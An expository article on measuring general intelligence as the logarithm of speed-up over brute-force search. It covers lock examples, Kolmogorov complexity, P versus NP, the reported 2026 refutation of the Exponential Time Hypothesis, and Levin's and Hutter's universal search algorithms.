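# Speed-up over brute-force search as a measure of general intelligence

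## Brute-force search and how a speed-up over it is counted

Brute-force search, also called exhaustive search, solves a problem by trying candidates one after another until one passes a check, without using any structure of the problem. Given enough time, it will open any combination lock and solve any finite puzzle with checkable answers. But it can take thousands of years on some problems that people, animals and computer programs solve in minutes. Several authors have therefore proposed measuring intelligence by how much faster than brute-force search a system finds an answer.

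### A lock as a search problem

A bicycle lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 possible settings, from 000 to 999. These settings are the candidates, and together they make up the search space. A tug on the shackle is the verifier, the procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate. Each try takes some effort, say three seconds to turn the dials and tug. The candidates, the verifier and the effort per try are enough to define a search problem. A good verifier is not enough for a good search method, because a failed tug at 417 rules out that setting but gives no hint about which one to try next.

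The expected length of a blind search depends on whether the searcher keeps track of the candidates it has tried, a distinction made in *Quantum searches on highly symmetric graphs* (2008). With N candidates and M solutions, a searcher that doesn't keep track, and so may repeat candidates, succeeds on each try with probability p = M/N. The expected number of tries E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, since the searcher always makes one try and, if it fails, is back at the start. So E = 1/p = N/M, which for the bicycle lock is 1,000 tries, or 50 minutes. This is only an average, and a thief who guesses this way still has a 37% chance of not having opened the lock after 1,000 tries.

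A searcher who never repeats a candidate needs (N + 1)/(M + 1) tries on average. *Generalization of Grover's Algorithm to Multiobject Search in Quantum Computing, Part I* proves this by summing over every possible position of the first success. A shorter proof puts the candidates in random order, so that the M solutions split the N − M failures into M + 1 stretches, which by symmetry have the same average length. On average, then, (N − M)/(M + 1) failures come before the first solution, and adding one try for the solution itself gives (N + 1)/(M + 1). The bicycle lock now takes 500.5 tries on average, or about 25 minutes, and never more than 1,000 tries.

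If the lock is worn and opens at four settings, the two formulas give 250 and 200.2. They differ most when there is a single solution, but even then only by a factor of two at most, which is small compared with the speed-ups that matter in this subject.

The second formula assumes that the order in which options are tried is unrelated to where the solutions lie. Someone who counts up from 000 will need all 1,000 tries if the owner chose 999. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015), the model searcher inspects options in random order, partly so that nobody can arrange them to defeat it.

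### Speed-up and its logarithm

Suppose a thief has seen the owner set the first dial to 7. A hundred settings remain, and picking among them at random takes 100 tries on average instead of 1,000. The baseline is the blind method used for comparison, here random picking among all 1,000 settings. The speed-up is the baseline's expected number of tries divided by the solver's on the same problem, which is 10 in this case.

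The definition compares total effort, and tries are only part of that. If the thief spent 25 minutes watching from behind a hedge to learn that first digit, the whole job took an average of 30 minutes, compared with 50 for the baseline, and the speed-up drops from 10 to about 1.7.

Most authors report the logarithm of the speed-up. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit means the solver has halved the expected work. In base 10 the unit is the order of magnitude. A speed-up of 10 is one order of magnitude, or 3.3 bits. If the thief also learns that the last digit is even, the remaining settings halve to 50 and the speed-up rises to 20. This speed-up is the product of the two factors (10 × 2), so its logarithm is the sum of theirs (3.3 bits + 1 bit = 4.3 bits).

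This additivity is the reason for using a logarithm. Ortega and colleagues asked for a measure of search difficulty that depends continuously on the chance of hitting the target in one random draw, falls as that chance rises, and adds up when a searcher narrows the space in stages. If one stage keeps a fraction q of the space and the next keeps a fraction p of what is left, the two together keep pq. The measure f must then satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q), and the only functions that meet all the conditions are negative logarithms, in any base. If the chance of a hit in one draw is p, the expected number of draws is 1/p, so the measure is the logarithm of that number.

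Bits measured separately for each hint can be added only if the hints are independent. There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000, so the hint "the setting is prime" gives a speed-up of about 6, or 2.6 bits. The hint "the setting is odd" gives 1 bit on its own, but the two together still give only 2.6 bits, because every prime except 2 is odd. When hints overlap, the bits still add if the second hint is counted by the settings it rules out after the first.

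### The explosion that intelligence has to avert

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each, which makes 10^20 combinations. A blind search without repeats tries about half of them, or 5 × 10^19. If the safe is defective, so that each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can settle one dial at a time, with about 50 tries for each, or 500 in all. The speed-up is 10^17, which is 17 orders of magnitude or 56 bits.

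A safe with only one dial takes the burglar about 50 tries with or without the click, so the speed-up is 1 and the log speed-up is zero. Adding the log speed-ups of the ten dials therefore gives zero, although the log speed-up for the whole safe is 17. All of the gain comes from turning one problem with 10^20 candidates into ten problems with a hundred each. Log speed-ups add when successive cuts shrink the same space of candidates, but not when a solver splits a problem into pieces that are scored separately.

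An eleventh dial would add 50 tries for the burglar with the clicking safe, but it would make the blind search a hundred times longer. At a billion settings a second, blind search takes about 1,600 years to open the ten-dial safe and about 160,000 years to open the eleven-dial one. Growth in which each added part multiplies the work is exponential, and it occurs in nearly every problem built from a series of choices. In a game with B possible moves at each turn, there are B^D ways to play the next D turns.

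Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of research on artificial intelligence, argued in 1976 that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. It follows that intelligence should be judged by the search that would have been necessary without it, not by the amount of searching done. For example, one could solve the equation AX + B = CX + D by guessing numbers for X and checking each, but anyone who knows algebra can subtract CX and B from both sides and divide by A − C without making a wrong guess. The baseline in a speed-up is in this sense counterfactual, because it is the amount of search the solver would have needed without such knowledge.

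In another of their examples, two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. They cannot, but blind search would have to try every arrangement to establish this, since it would never find a solution at which to stop. It is quicker to notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the solver can rule out a covering without searching through arrangements.

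A speed-up depends on the problem as well as on the solver. Newell and Simon noted that if solutions are scattered at random through the search space, with no detectable pattern, no system can do better than another except by luck. For example, if a bicycle lock has a randomly chosen setting and makes no clicks that help reveal it, a speed-up of 1 doesn't show that the thief lacks ability.

### General intelligence, and the appeal of a single number

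A burglar with good hearing has a speed-up of 10^17 on one kind of defective safe and perhaps none on anything else. General intelligence requires competence across a wide range of problems, including kinds the system has not met before. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed their common features into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition covers breadth but leaves out how much time or computation the agent needs to work out what to do. A definition in the collection by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum is much closer to the idea of speed-up. They define intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what appears beforehand to be an immense search space, but they do not require this ability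 to extend across many kinds of problems.

The logarithm of the speed-up over brute-force search would be a useful measure of general intelligence. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, and a test is of little further use once the candidates get everything right. A log speed-up is zero when a system does no better than blind search, and its unit is the same for opening a lock as for proving a theorem. It could be used to rank systems built for quite different work, or to forecast progress by plotting each year's best score and extending the line. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) already applies such a measure to living organisms, taking the base-10 logarithm of the resources a random walk uses divided by those the organism uses.

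Each problem limits how high a score can be. If we count tries, the best possible result is a correct first try, so even the most intelligent thief can score at most 10 bits against random picking on the bicycle lock. A higher score requires a larger problem, and a general score requires a way to combine results from problems that have little in common.

### Program length and shared information

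Some hints do not narrow the search to a definite set of settings. Suppose the thief knows only that the owner likes patterns. To use that hint, the thief needs to order the settings from most to least patterned. One way to do this, from the theory of computation, is to rank each setting by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, with the shortest first.

The Python program print("01"*5000) outputs the string 0101…01, ten thousand digits long. The program is 16 characters, or 128 bits at 8 bits per character, while the string written out in full takes 10,000 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts on a fixed universal computer. A universal computer can run any program, given a suitable translation. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea of Kolmogorov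 complexity independently in the 1960s.

Few strings have a program as short as this one's. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the counting argument in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so most strings cannot have a short one. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 2^k have a program more than k bits shorter than the string. For k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. A record of 10,000 coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity of about 10,000 bits. A thief who believes in patterns would try the settings with short programs first. Solomonoff's universal prior expresses this belief as probabilities by giving more weight to strings with short programs.

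K(x) depends on the choice of computer, but only up to a constant. Putting a Java interpreter written in Lisp in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a Lisp program for x. It is longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can dominate K(x) for short ones. For example, the program print("01"*32) takes 112 bits to produce a 64-bit string. For any short string, one can even design a universal computer that prints it in response to a single bit. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore treat the theory as being about how complexity grows as strings get longer, and give little meaning to the exact complexity of any single string.

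No program can compute K(x) for every x, either. Compression software such as gzip gives an upper bound, with no guarantee that the bound is close. Leonid Levin (2010), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, the translation of a dissertation from 1971, points out that anyone who did know K(x) could find a shortest program by exhaustive search. (This is not the Levin of the random-walk measure, who is the biologist Michael Levin.)

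The same dissertation gives Kolmogorov's definition of conditional complexity, K(x|y), as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. The related algorithmic mutual information, I(x:y), is the number of bits by which knowing y shortens the shortest description of x. Grünwald and Vitányi define it as K(x) − K(x|y*), where y* is the shortest program for y, which makes I(x:y) and I(y:x) equal up to a constant. For example, the string 1001011101 is 0110100010 with 0 and 1 exchanged, but at ten digits the instruction "exchange 0 and 1" takes more bits than it saves. For a record of a thousand coin tosses and the same tosses with heads and tails exchanged, the mutual information is close to 1,000 bits, whereas for two separate records of a thousand tosses it is almost certainly close to zero.

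Mutual information can translate directly into speed-up. Suppose a bicycle lock has twenty dials of ten digits each, with a random setting that takes 66 bits to describe. A scrap of paper with the first twelve digits has about 40 bits of mutual information with the setting. It reduces the number of candidates from 10^20 to 10^8, which is a speed-up of 10^12, and the base-2 logarithm of 10^12 is also about 40.

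The match fails when the information is hard to extract. Suppose the setting is a prime number and the paper shows its product with a second, larger prime. A few lines of code that divide the product by 2, 3, 4 and so on will recover the setting, so K(x|y) is tiny and the paper contains nearly all the information about the setting. But this code is itself a brute-force search that may need up to 10^20 divisions, so a thief who relies on it gains nothing over trying every setting. Much faster ways of factoring exist, but Kolmogorov complexity does not distinguish them from the slow one, because it measures the length of a program and not its running time.

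## Efficient computation defined as improvement on exhaustive search

A function is computable if some program halts with the right answer on every input. Every problem with a finite list of candidates and a working verifier is computable, because brute-force search solves it. Computability therefore does not distinguish Simon's burglar, who listens for clicks, from one who tries all 10^20 combinations. Efficiency does, because computing efficiently means, roughly, getting the answer much sooner than enumeration would. The idea of efficient computation took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, when mathematicians in several countries began to ask how much of an exhaustive search one can avoid.

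### Gödel's letter and the Soviet work on perebor

In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a machine that searches for proofs. Such a machine can determine whether a statement has a proof of n symbols by writing out every string of n symbols and checking each one. But even for a very short proof of 100 symbols, an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings. Gödel asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine. If it grew only like n or n², he wrote, a machine could do all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. He also asked how far below exhaustive search one can generally reduce the number of steps in finite combinatorial problems.

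Soviet mathematicians worked on the same question under the name perebor, Russian for exhaustive search. Levin, in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, traces their interest to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, many of whose constructions required searching through all configurations. Sergey Yablonsky published a paper that he believed proved no method could solve one such problem in less than exponential time. Kolmogorov considered the claim baseless because the proof covered only one type of algorithm, and another type might still be fast.

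Kolmogorov also ran a seminar where he challenged mathematicians with the idea that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires about n² steps, as the school method does. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster way. He split each number in half, the first into a and b, the second into c and d. The school method multiplies all four pairs, ac, ad, bc and bd. But the answer only requires ac, bd and the sum ad + bc, and that sum equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, so three multiplications are enough. The same trick works on the halves, and so on down to single digits. Two 1,024-digit numbers take about 59,000 single-digit multiplications this way (3^10) instead of about a million (4^10). Later methods brought the number of steps close to n. Levin concludes that common sense is a poor guide to how hard a problem is.

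In 1969, Michael Dekhtiar proved that finding an input that produces a given output can take exponential time, even for a simple function, with any algorithm that can only submit guesses to a black box. A bicycle lock that doesn't click when a digit is right is an example of such a box. The proof does not apply to most problems in mathematics and engineering, because the solver can read the conditions that a solution has to meet and reason about them.

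### Edmonds's "good" algorithms, and P versus NP

Jack Edmonds encountered the question in 1965 while working on a pairing problem. The goal is to form as many pairs as possible from a group of people, given a list of who is willing to share a room with whom. If everyone is willing to share with everyone, there are about 650 million ways to pair off 20 people and 3 × 10^23 ways to pair off 40. Edmonds found an algorithm whose number of steps grows no faster than n^4 for n people. The value of n^4 is 160,000 for 20 people and 2.56 million for 40.

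Listing every pairing also solves the matching problem, so Edmonds needed a word for what was good about his matching algorithm. According to *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026), he spent two pages of the paper defining a "good" algorithm as one whose running time stays below a fixed function of the problem's size on every instance. Exponential functions did not qualify. Later theorists, including Richard Karp, settled on polynomial time, meaning at most about n^k steps for a problem of size n and some fixed k. Doubling n multiplies n^4 by 16 but squares 2^n.

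The definition is crude. Edmonds worried that a rigid criterion might hold back useful algorithms that did not meet it. Recht complains that an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps counts as good, although nobody could ever run it.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a solution that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Brute-force search solves every problem in NP, and P versus NP is the question of whether every such problem can also be solved in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula such as (a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) can be true. Each bracket, called a clause, has up to three variables. Setting a and c to true satisfies both clauses in this example. With n variables, brute-force search has up to 2^n settings to try.

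In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Levin independently showed that some problems in NP have the property that every other problem in NP translates into them. These problems are called NP-complete. 3-SAT is one, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would show that P = NP. Such an algorithm would also make possible the fast theorem-proving machine that Gödel described. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, writes that if P = NP one could in theory find a proof of any theorem efficiently, provided its formal proof was not too long.

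### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

An algorithm can be far faster than brute force without running in polynomial time, and its log speed-up can grow without limit while large problems remain infeasible. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, gives about 1.307^n as the best running time proved for 3-SAT before October 2026. For 100 variables that is about 4 × 10^11 steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with 10^30 for brute force, so the speed-up is 3 × 10^18, or 61 bits. For 1,000 variables the speed-up is 614 bits, but the algorithm still needs 2^386 steps, which no computer could ever finish.

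In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The 1.307^n algorithm takes about 2^(0.386n) steps, so c can be at most about 0.386. A stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), concerns k-SAT, in which clauses have up to k variables. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, so the best possible exponent approaches that of brute force as clauses get longer.

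An algorithm runs in 2^o(n) time if the exponent of its running time, divided by n, tends to zero as n grows. For example, the exponent of 2^√n is a tenth of n when n = 100 and a hundredth of n when n = 10,000. For every c > 0, such a running time is less than 2^(cn) once n is large enough, so a single 2^o(n) algorithm for 3-SAT would refute ETH.

OpenAI announced one on 26 October 2026. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it solves k-SAT for every fixed k, and even counts the solutions, in time

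(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where m is the number of clauses and each O stands for an unspecified constant factor. SETH falls too, because it implies ETH. OpenAI also supplied a proof in the proof checker Lean, for a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another such algorithm, also with a Lean proof. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October with no human input.

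Researchers had derived many other hardness results from ETH and SETH. One concerns finding cliques, which are groups of people who all know each other. Trying every group of k people out of n takes about n^k steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do essentially better. Now that ETH is known to be false, this result needs a new proof, though Fortnow points out that it may still be true.

The OpenAI algorithm brings no improvement for much of NP, including Subset Sum (choosing some of n numbers so that they add up to a given total) and the Traveling Salesman problem. The best algorithms for these two still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps, respectively. Translating them into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. For subexponential algorithms on all of NP, the exponent for 3-SAT would have to grow more slowly than every fixed power of n, such as n^0.01, and the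 new exponent grows much faster than that. P = NP would require a polynomial running time. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, covered two proofs of a related conjecture about algebra.

The refutation also has no effect on the formulas people solve in practice. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the new exponent is 0.97n for a million variables, much worse than the old 0.386n, and it matches the old one only at about 10^168 variables. The algorithm itself is even less practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that it performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm has a speed-up of 1 on every formula that anyone will ever write down.

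Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm with the new bound will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method used in practice. Such a solver sets variables one by one until it hits a contradiction, works out which of its choices caused it, and adds a clause that rules out that combination. It can be very fast on formulas from real applications, although nobody has a guarantee for it that comes close to the new bound. The method with the better asymptotic guarantee can therefore have the smaller measured speed-up.

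### Functions with no fastest program

A solver can't always be graded by how close it comes to the best possible program, because some functions have no best program, as Manuel Blum proved in 1967. His speed-up theorem says that for any computable amount of improvement, such as from t steps to log t, there is a computable function whose every program can be improved by that amount. If one program takes t steps, another takes at most log t, on all but finitely many inputs. The second program can be improved in the same way, and so on forever. The sequence can be endless because each improvement allows finitely many exceptions. On any one input the improvements have to stop somewhere, but each new program is still faster than the last on all sufficiently large inputs.

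For such a function, a score that divides the best program's running time by the solver's is undefined, while the speed-up over a fixed baseline is defined but has no upper limit. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, adds that the improved programs get longer and longer, and that no algorithm can generate the whole series. Hutter avoids the theorem by allowing only programs with a proof of correctness and a proven time bound.

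Blum's functions are artificial. For problems with a quick verifier, Levin's universal search is at most a constant factor slower than any other algorithm, so endless improvements from t to log t are impossible, though endless smaller ones might be possible. In a 2021 talk, Levin posed as an open question whether an NP-complete search problem can have an algorithm so fast that no other algorithm is ten times faster on infinitely many instances.

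### Processes with no short cut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what happens after t steps is to run all t steps. The baseline here is step-by-step simulation instead of a search through candidates, and his claim implies that no method can achieve a speed-up much above 1 for these processes.

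A process is reducible if some program, given t, outputs the state after t steps, and the program's running time as a fraction of the time simulation takes approaches zero as t grows. Otherwise the process is irreducible. Compound interest, for example, is reducible. Simulating 1,000 years of growth at 5% takes a thousand multiplications by 1.05, but repeated squaring computes 1.05^1000 in 14 multiplications.

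No shortcut can predict the output of every program. Suppose a predictor could compute, in t/2 steps, what any program will have printed by step t, for any t. Then one could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and prints something other than the prediction before step t. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no such predictor can exist. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used a similar argument in 1965 to prove that computers can solve more problems when given more time.

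The argument does not settle whether a particular process has a short cut. Wolfram's best-known candidate for a process without one is Rule 30, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step, each cell's new colour depending on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. In 2019 Wolfram was offering a prize for determining whether finding the colour of the middle cell after n steps takes at least about n operations, so irreducibility was still a conjecture even for this simple rule.

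Whether a computation looks irreducible can also depend on what the solver knows. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed encrypting a message with a key hidden by a long series of squarings, where each step keeps only the remainder after division by a large number N. They assumed that an outsider would have to do the squarings one after another. But N is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows them can compute the final result almost directly.

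### What a problem allows and what a solver achieves

A problem limits how much speed-up over exhaustive search is possible, and solvers differ in how much of it they achieve. One can measure a solver's speed-up by counting its steps.

In a table of numbers with 20 rows and 20 columns, there are 2.4 × 10^18 ways to choose one number from each row so that no two share a column. Multiplying the 20 numbers in each selection and adding up all the products gives the permanent of the table. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products get a minus sign according to a fixed rule. A student who knows Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving equations, can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. The same student may be far slower at finding the permanent, even though their intelligence hasn't changed.

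In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that the permanent is harder to compute than the determinant when only additions and multiplications are allowed. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the number of operations needed grows faster than any polynomial for the permanent, whereas a polynomial number is enough for the determinant. Nobody knows yet whether an ordinary program, which can do more than add and multiply, could compute the permanent in polynomial time.

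Limits on speed-up are hard to prove because one has to rule out every faster algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a single fast algorithm is enough to show that a large speed-up is possible. Yablonsky's proof failed Kolmogorov's test because it did not rule out every such algorithm. In practice, people have often relied on the fact that many clever researchers had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm.

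Two results from October 2026 weakened that kind of evidence. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. A well-known algorithm takes about n² steps, and most experts believed that no algorithm could lower the exponent. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author on the blog, reports in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic has lowered it to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, this saves about 1% of the steps if the constant factors are equal. Anthropic also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, from 3 to 2.9995. Gasarch suggests adopting weaker conjectures, such as an exponent of at least 1.5 for 3SUM, at least until AI finds an algorithm with a lower one.

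Matrix multiplication, which combines two n × n tables of numbers into a third, shows how a solver's grade depends on the baseline. The textbook method takes about 2n³ steps. In 2002 Hutter could point to an algorithm with exponent 2.81, but did not know whether one close to 2 existed. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI has brought the exponent down to just above 2.25. It cannot go below 2, because writing down the answer already takes n² steps. A program with exponent 2.81 has the same speed-up over the textbook method as it had in 2002, but its grade against the best known algorithm would now be lower.

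All these limits apply to whole families of instances. For a single instance, such as a bicycle lock set to 417, the fastest program just prints 417, so the allowed speed-up is always the largest possible and doesn't measure how hard the lock is. Measuring the difficulty of a single instance requires a rule that takes away the advantage of a program that already contains the answer. Levin's universal search has such a rule, because it gives longer programs a smaller share of the running time.

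## Levin's universal search, Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

A program that opens the bicycle lock by printing 417 has to contain that number, which takes about 10 bits. Levin's universal search halves a program's share of the running time for every extra bit of length, so these 10 bits cut the program's share by a factor of about 1,000. The search therefore saves nothing over trying all of the roughly 1,000 settings.

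Levin published universal search in 1973 in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, the two-page paper that also contained his NP-complete problems. He stated without proof that every search problem with a quick verifier has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and an added polynomial term. In 2021 Levin recalled that Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract and was more interested in the NP-complete problems. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, reports that readers overlooked the theorem in their excitement about the rest of the paper.

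### The algorithm and its bound

If nobody knows which of two methods solves a problem faster, running them in turn, one step each, takes at most about twice as long as the faster method alone. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives the example of two standard ways to search a tree of choices, depth-first and breadth-first, and says that people presumably ran methods side by side like this long before 1973. Levin extended the idea to all programs. Because there are infinitely many programs, they cannot get equal shares of the time, and a program of l bits gets the share 2^-l.

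The shares must add up to at most 1, so Levin search uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 get shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With any such code, tossing a coin for each bit and stopping as soon as the program is complete produces a particular program of l bits with probability 2^-l, which is its share. At most one program can come out, so the shares add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

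The search runs in phases, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Phase i has these steps:

1. Take every program p whose length l(p) is at most i.
2. Run it for up to 2^(i−l(p)) steps, including the time for checking its output.
3. Stop if an output passes the check. If none does, go on to phase i + 1.

In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each new phase restarts the programs with twice as much time. Programs that never halt don't stall the search, because it cuts them off when their time is up.

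By Kraft's inequality, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, so the phases up to and including i take fewer than 2^(i+1) steps in total. Suppose a program of length l finds and checks a solution in t steps. It succeeds in the first phase i that gives it at least t steps. Its time limit doubles with each phase, so it gets fewer than 2t steps in that phase, and 2^i is less than 2·2^l·t. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4·2^l·t steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) presents a version of this proof by Solomonoff that gives 2·2^l·t, which is correct if t is a power of two.

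Suppose the answer to a problem is a string of 60 bits, and some 20-bit program finds and checks it in 1,000 steps. Levin search runs this program for up to 1,024 steps in phase 30, so it finishes within 2^31 steps in total, even if nobody knows the program in advance. Enumerating the 60-bit strings takes up to 2^60 checks. At a billion steps a second, and one step per check, Levin search takes about 2 seconds and enumeration up to 37 years.

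If the shortest fast program has 100 bits instead, the same calculation gives 2^111 steps, far more than enumeration takes. Levin search would stop sooner, when it reached a program that just prints the answer. Such a program needs 60 bits for the answer and perhaps 15 more for the print instruction and for marking where the answer ends. If printing and checking take 64 steps, the bound is 2^82 steps, still four million times as many as enumeration takes. Levin search beats enumeration only if a program much shorter than the answer can find the answer reasonably fast.

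Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, notes that Levin search never stops if there is no solution. Given the chessboard with two missing corners, it would search forever for a covering. It could instead look for a proof that no covering exists, since a program can check proofs too.

A check can also be unreliable. For example, a single win proves little in a game that involves chance. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts Levin search to such tasks by repeating each program until its average score is clearly above or below the pass mark. At 95% confidence, this takes about 3.84σ²/m² trials, where σ is the standard deviation of the score and m is the distance between the average and the pass mark. With σ = 0.5, a program whose average is 0.1 above the pass mark needs about 96 trials, and one whose average is 0.01 above it needs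 about 9,600. All of these trials count towards t.

### The universal prior and Levin's Kt

Solomonoff's universal prior uses the same coin tosses as the shares 2^-l. The weight of a string x is the chance that a program written by coin tosses outputs x, so every program of length l that outputs x adds 2^-l to the weight. If just two programs output x, one of 20 bits and one of 25 bits, the weight is 2^-20 + 2^-25, about 3% more than the shorter program gives alone. The shortest programs usually contribute most of the weight, so it is roughly 2^-K(x).

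To predict the next bit of a sequence with the prior, one takes every program whose output begins with the data so far and compares the total weights of the possible next bits. This works because, as Schmidhuber (2003) states in *The New AI*, for every computable probability distribution μ there is a constant c > 0 such that the prior gives every string x at least c·μ(x). If the data come from μ, the total expected error of the predictions stays below a fixed limit, however long the sequence gets. Levin search has a similar guarantee, in that it is at most a constant factor slower than any given program.

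Levin search combines these weights with running time. According to Chedid, it tries programs in decreasing order of probability divided by running time. A thief with several ideas for opening a lock should use the same rule, starting with the one that has the best chance of success per minute.

The base-2 logarithm of 2^l·t is l + log t. Levin's complexity Kt(x) is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that output x, where l is the program's length in bits and t is its running time. For search problems, Levin also counts the time to check the answer as part of t, and Levin search then takes about 2^Kt steps. In the example with the 20-bit program, Kt is at most about 30.

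The time term matters for the twenty-dial lock whose setting is a prime factor of a known product. A short program that tries every divisor needs up to 10^20 divisions, which adds 66 bits to its score, as many as it takes to write out a random setting. A faster factoring method would lower Kt considerably.

Kt also applies to a single instance of a problem. Levin's example is how hard it is to find a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as opposed to proofs of theorems in general. The shortest proof can be harder to find than a longer one, and so have a higher Kt.

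*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) applies the same sum to language models, with the model's chance of success in place of 2^-l. If a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt takes a million steps, the score is 10 + 20 = 30 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the billion steps expected before the first right answer.

### Why the prior is incomputable and Levin search is not

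Computing the exact weight of a string requires knowing every program that outputs it. One can run all programs in parallel and add 2^-l whenever a program of length l outputs the string. The sum rises towards the true weight, but some programs are always still running, and Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Some cases are obvious, such as a machine that moves back and forth between two cells forever, an example from *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020). But suppose the weight found so far is 2^-20 and a 5-bit program is still running after a billion steps. If it eventually outputs the string, the weight will be more than 30,000 times larger.

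The same difficulty makes K(x) incomputable, since a shorter program that is still running might eventually output x. Levin search avoids this difficulty because it needs only one output that passes the check, whatever the unfinished programs would do.

Kt is computable because a program that has run for long enough can no longer give the lowest value, even if it later outputs x. Suppose a 20-bit program outputs x in 1,000 steps. A 12-bit program can only achieve a lower Kt if it outputs x in fewer than 256,000 steps, so the search can stop it at that point. Programs longer than 30 bits cannot achieve a lower Kt however fast they are, which leaves a finite number to run.

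Schmidhuber builds a similar penalty into a prior. Under his Speed Prior, the total probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute is at most proportional to 1/t. One can compute its predictions to any desired accuracy, but this may take far too long in practice.

### Hutter's algorithm for problems without a quick check

Levin search is of little use if checking an answer takes about as long as finding it. Hutter gives the example of matrix multiplication, for which he knew of no check much faster than the multiplication itself. His algorithm of 2002 needs no verifier. It starts from any program that computes the right answers, however slowly, and looks for a faster program that provably gives the same ones. Three processes run at the same time:

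- One process, with 10% of the time, goes through all proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same answers as the original and takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x.
- Another, also with 10%, computes the time bounds t_p(x) of the programs found so far for the input at hand. It divides its time among them as Levin search does.
- The last process, with 80%, takes the program with the lowest known bound and runs it for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, switching whenever a better program turns up. The whole algorithm stops when a run finishes.

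The total time is at most

5·t_p(x) + d_p·(time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

for every program p that has such a proof. The factor of 5 comes from the last process. A program that needs t steps may have to wait for a run of nearly 2t steps, and the earlier runs together take about as long again. That makes 4t steps, which take 5t at 80% of full speed.

The algorithm improves on Levin search because the exponential time needed to find a good program no longer multiplies that program's running time. Most of this time is in the constant c_p, which does not grow with the input, and someone who uses the algorithm repeatedly only has to do that part of the search once. If the time bound is quick to compute, the algorithm takes about five times as long as the best provable program on large enough inputs.

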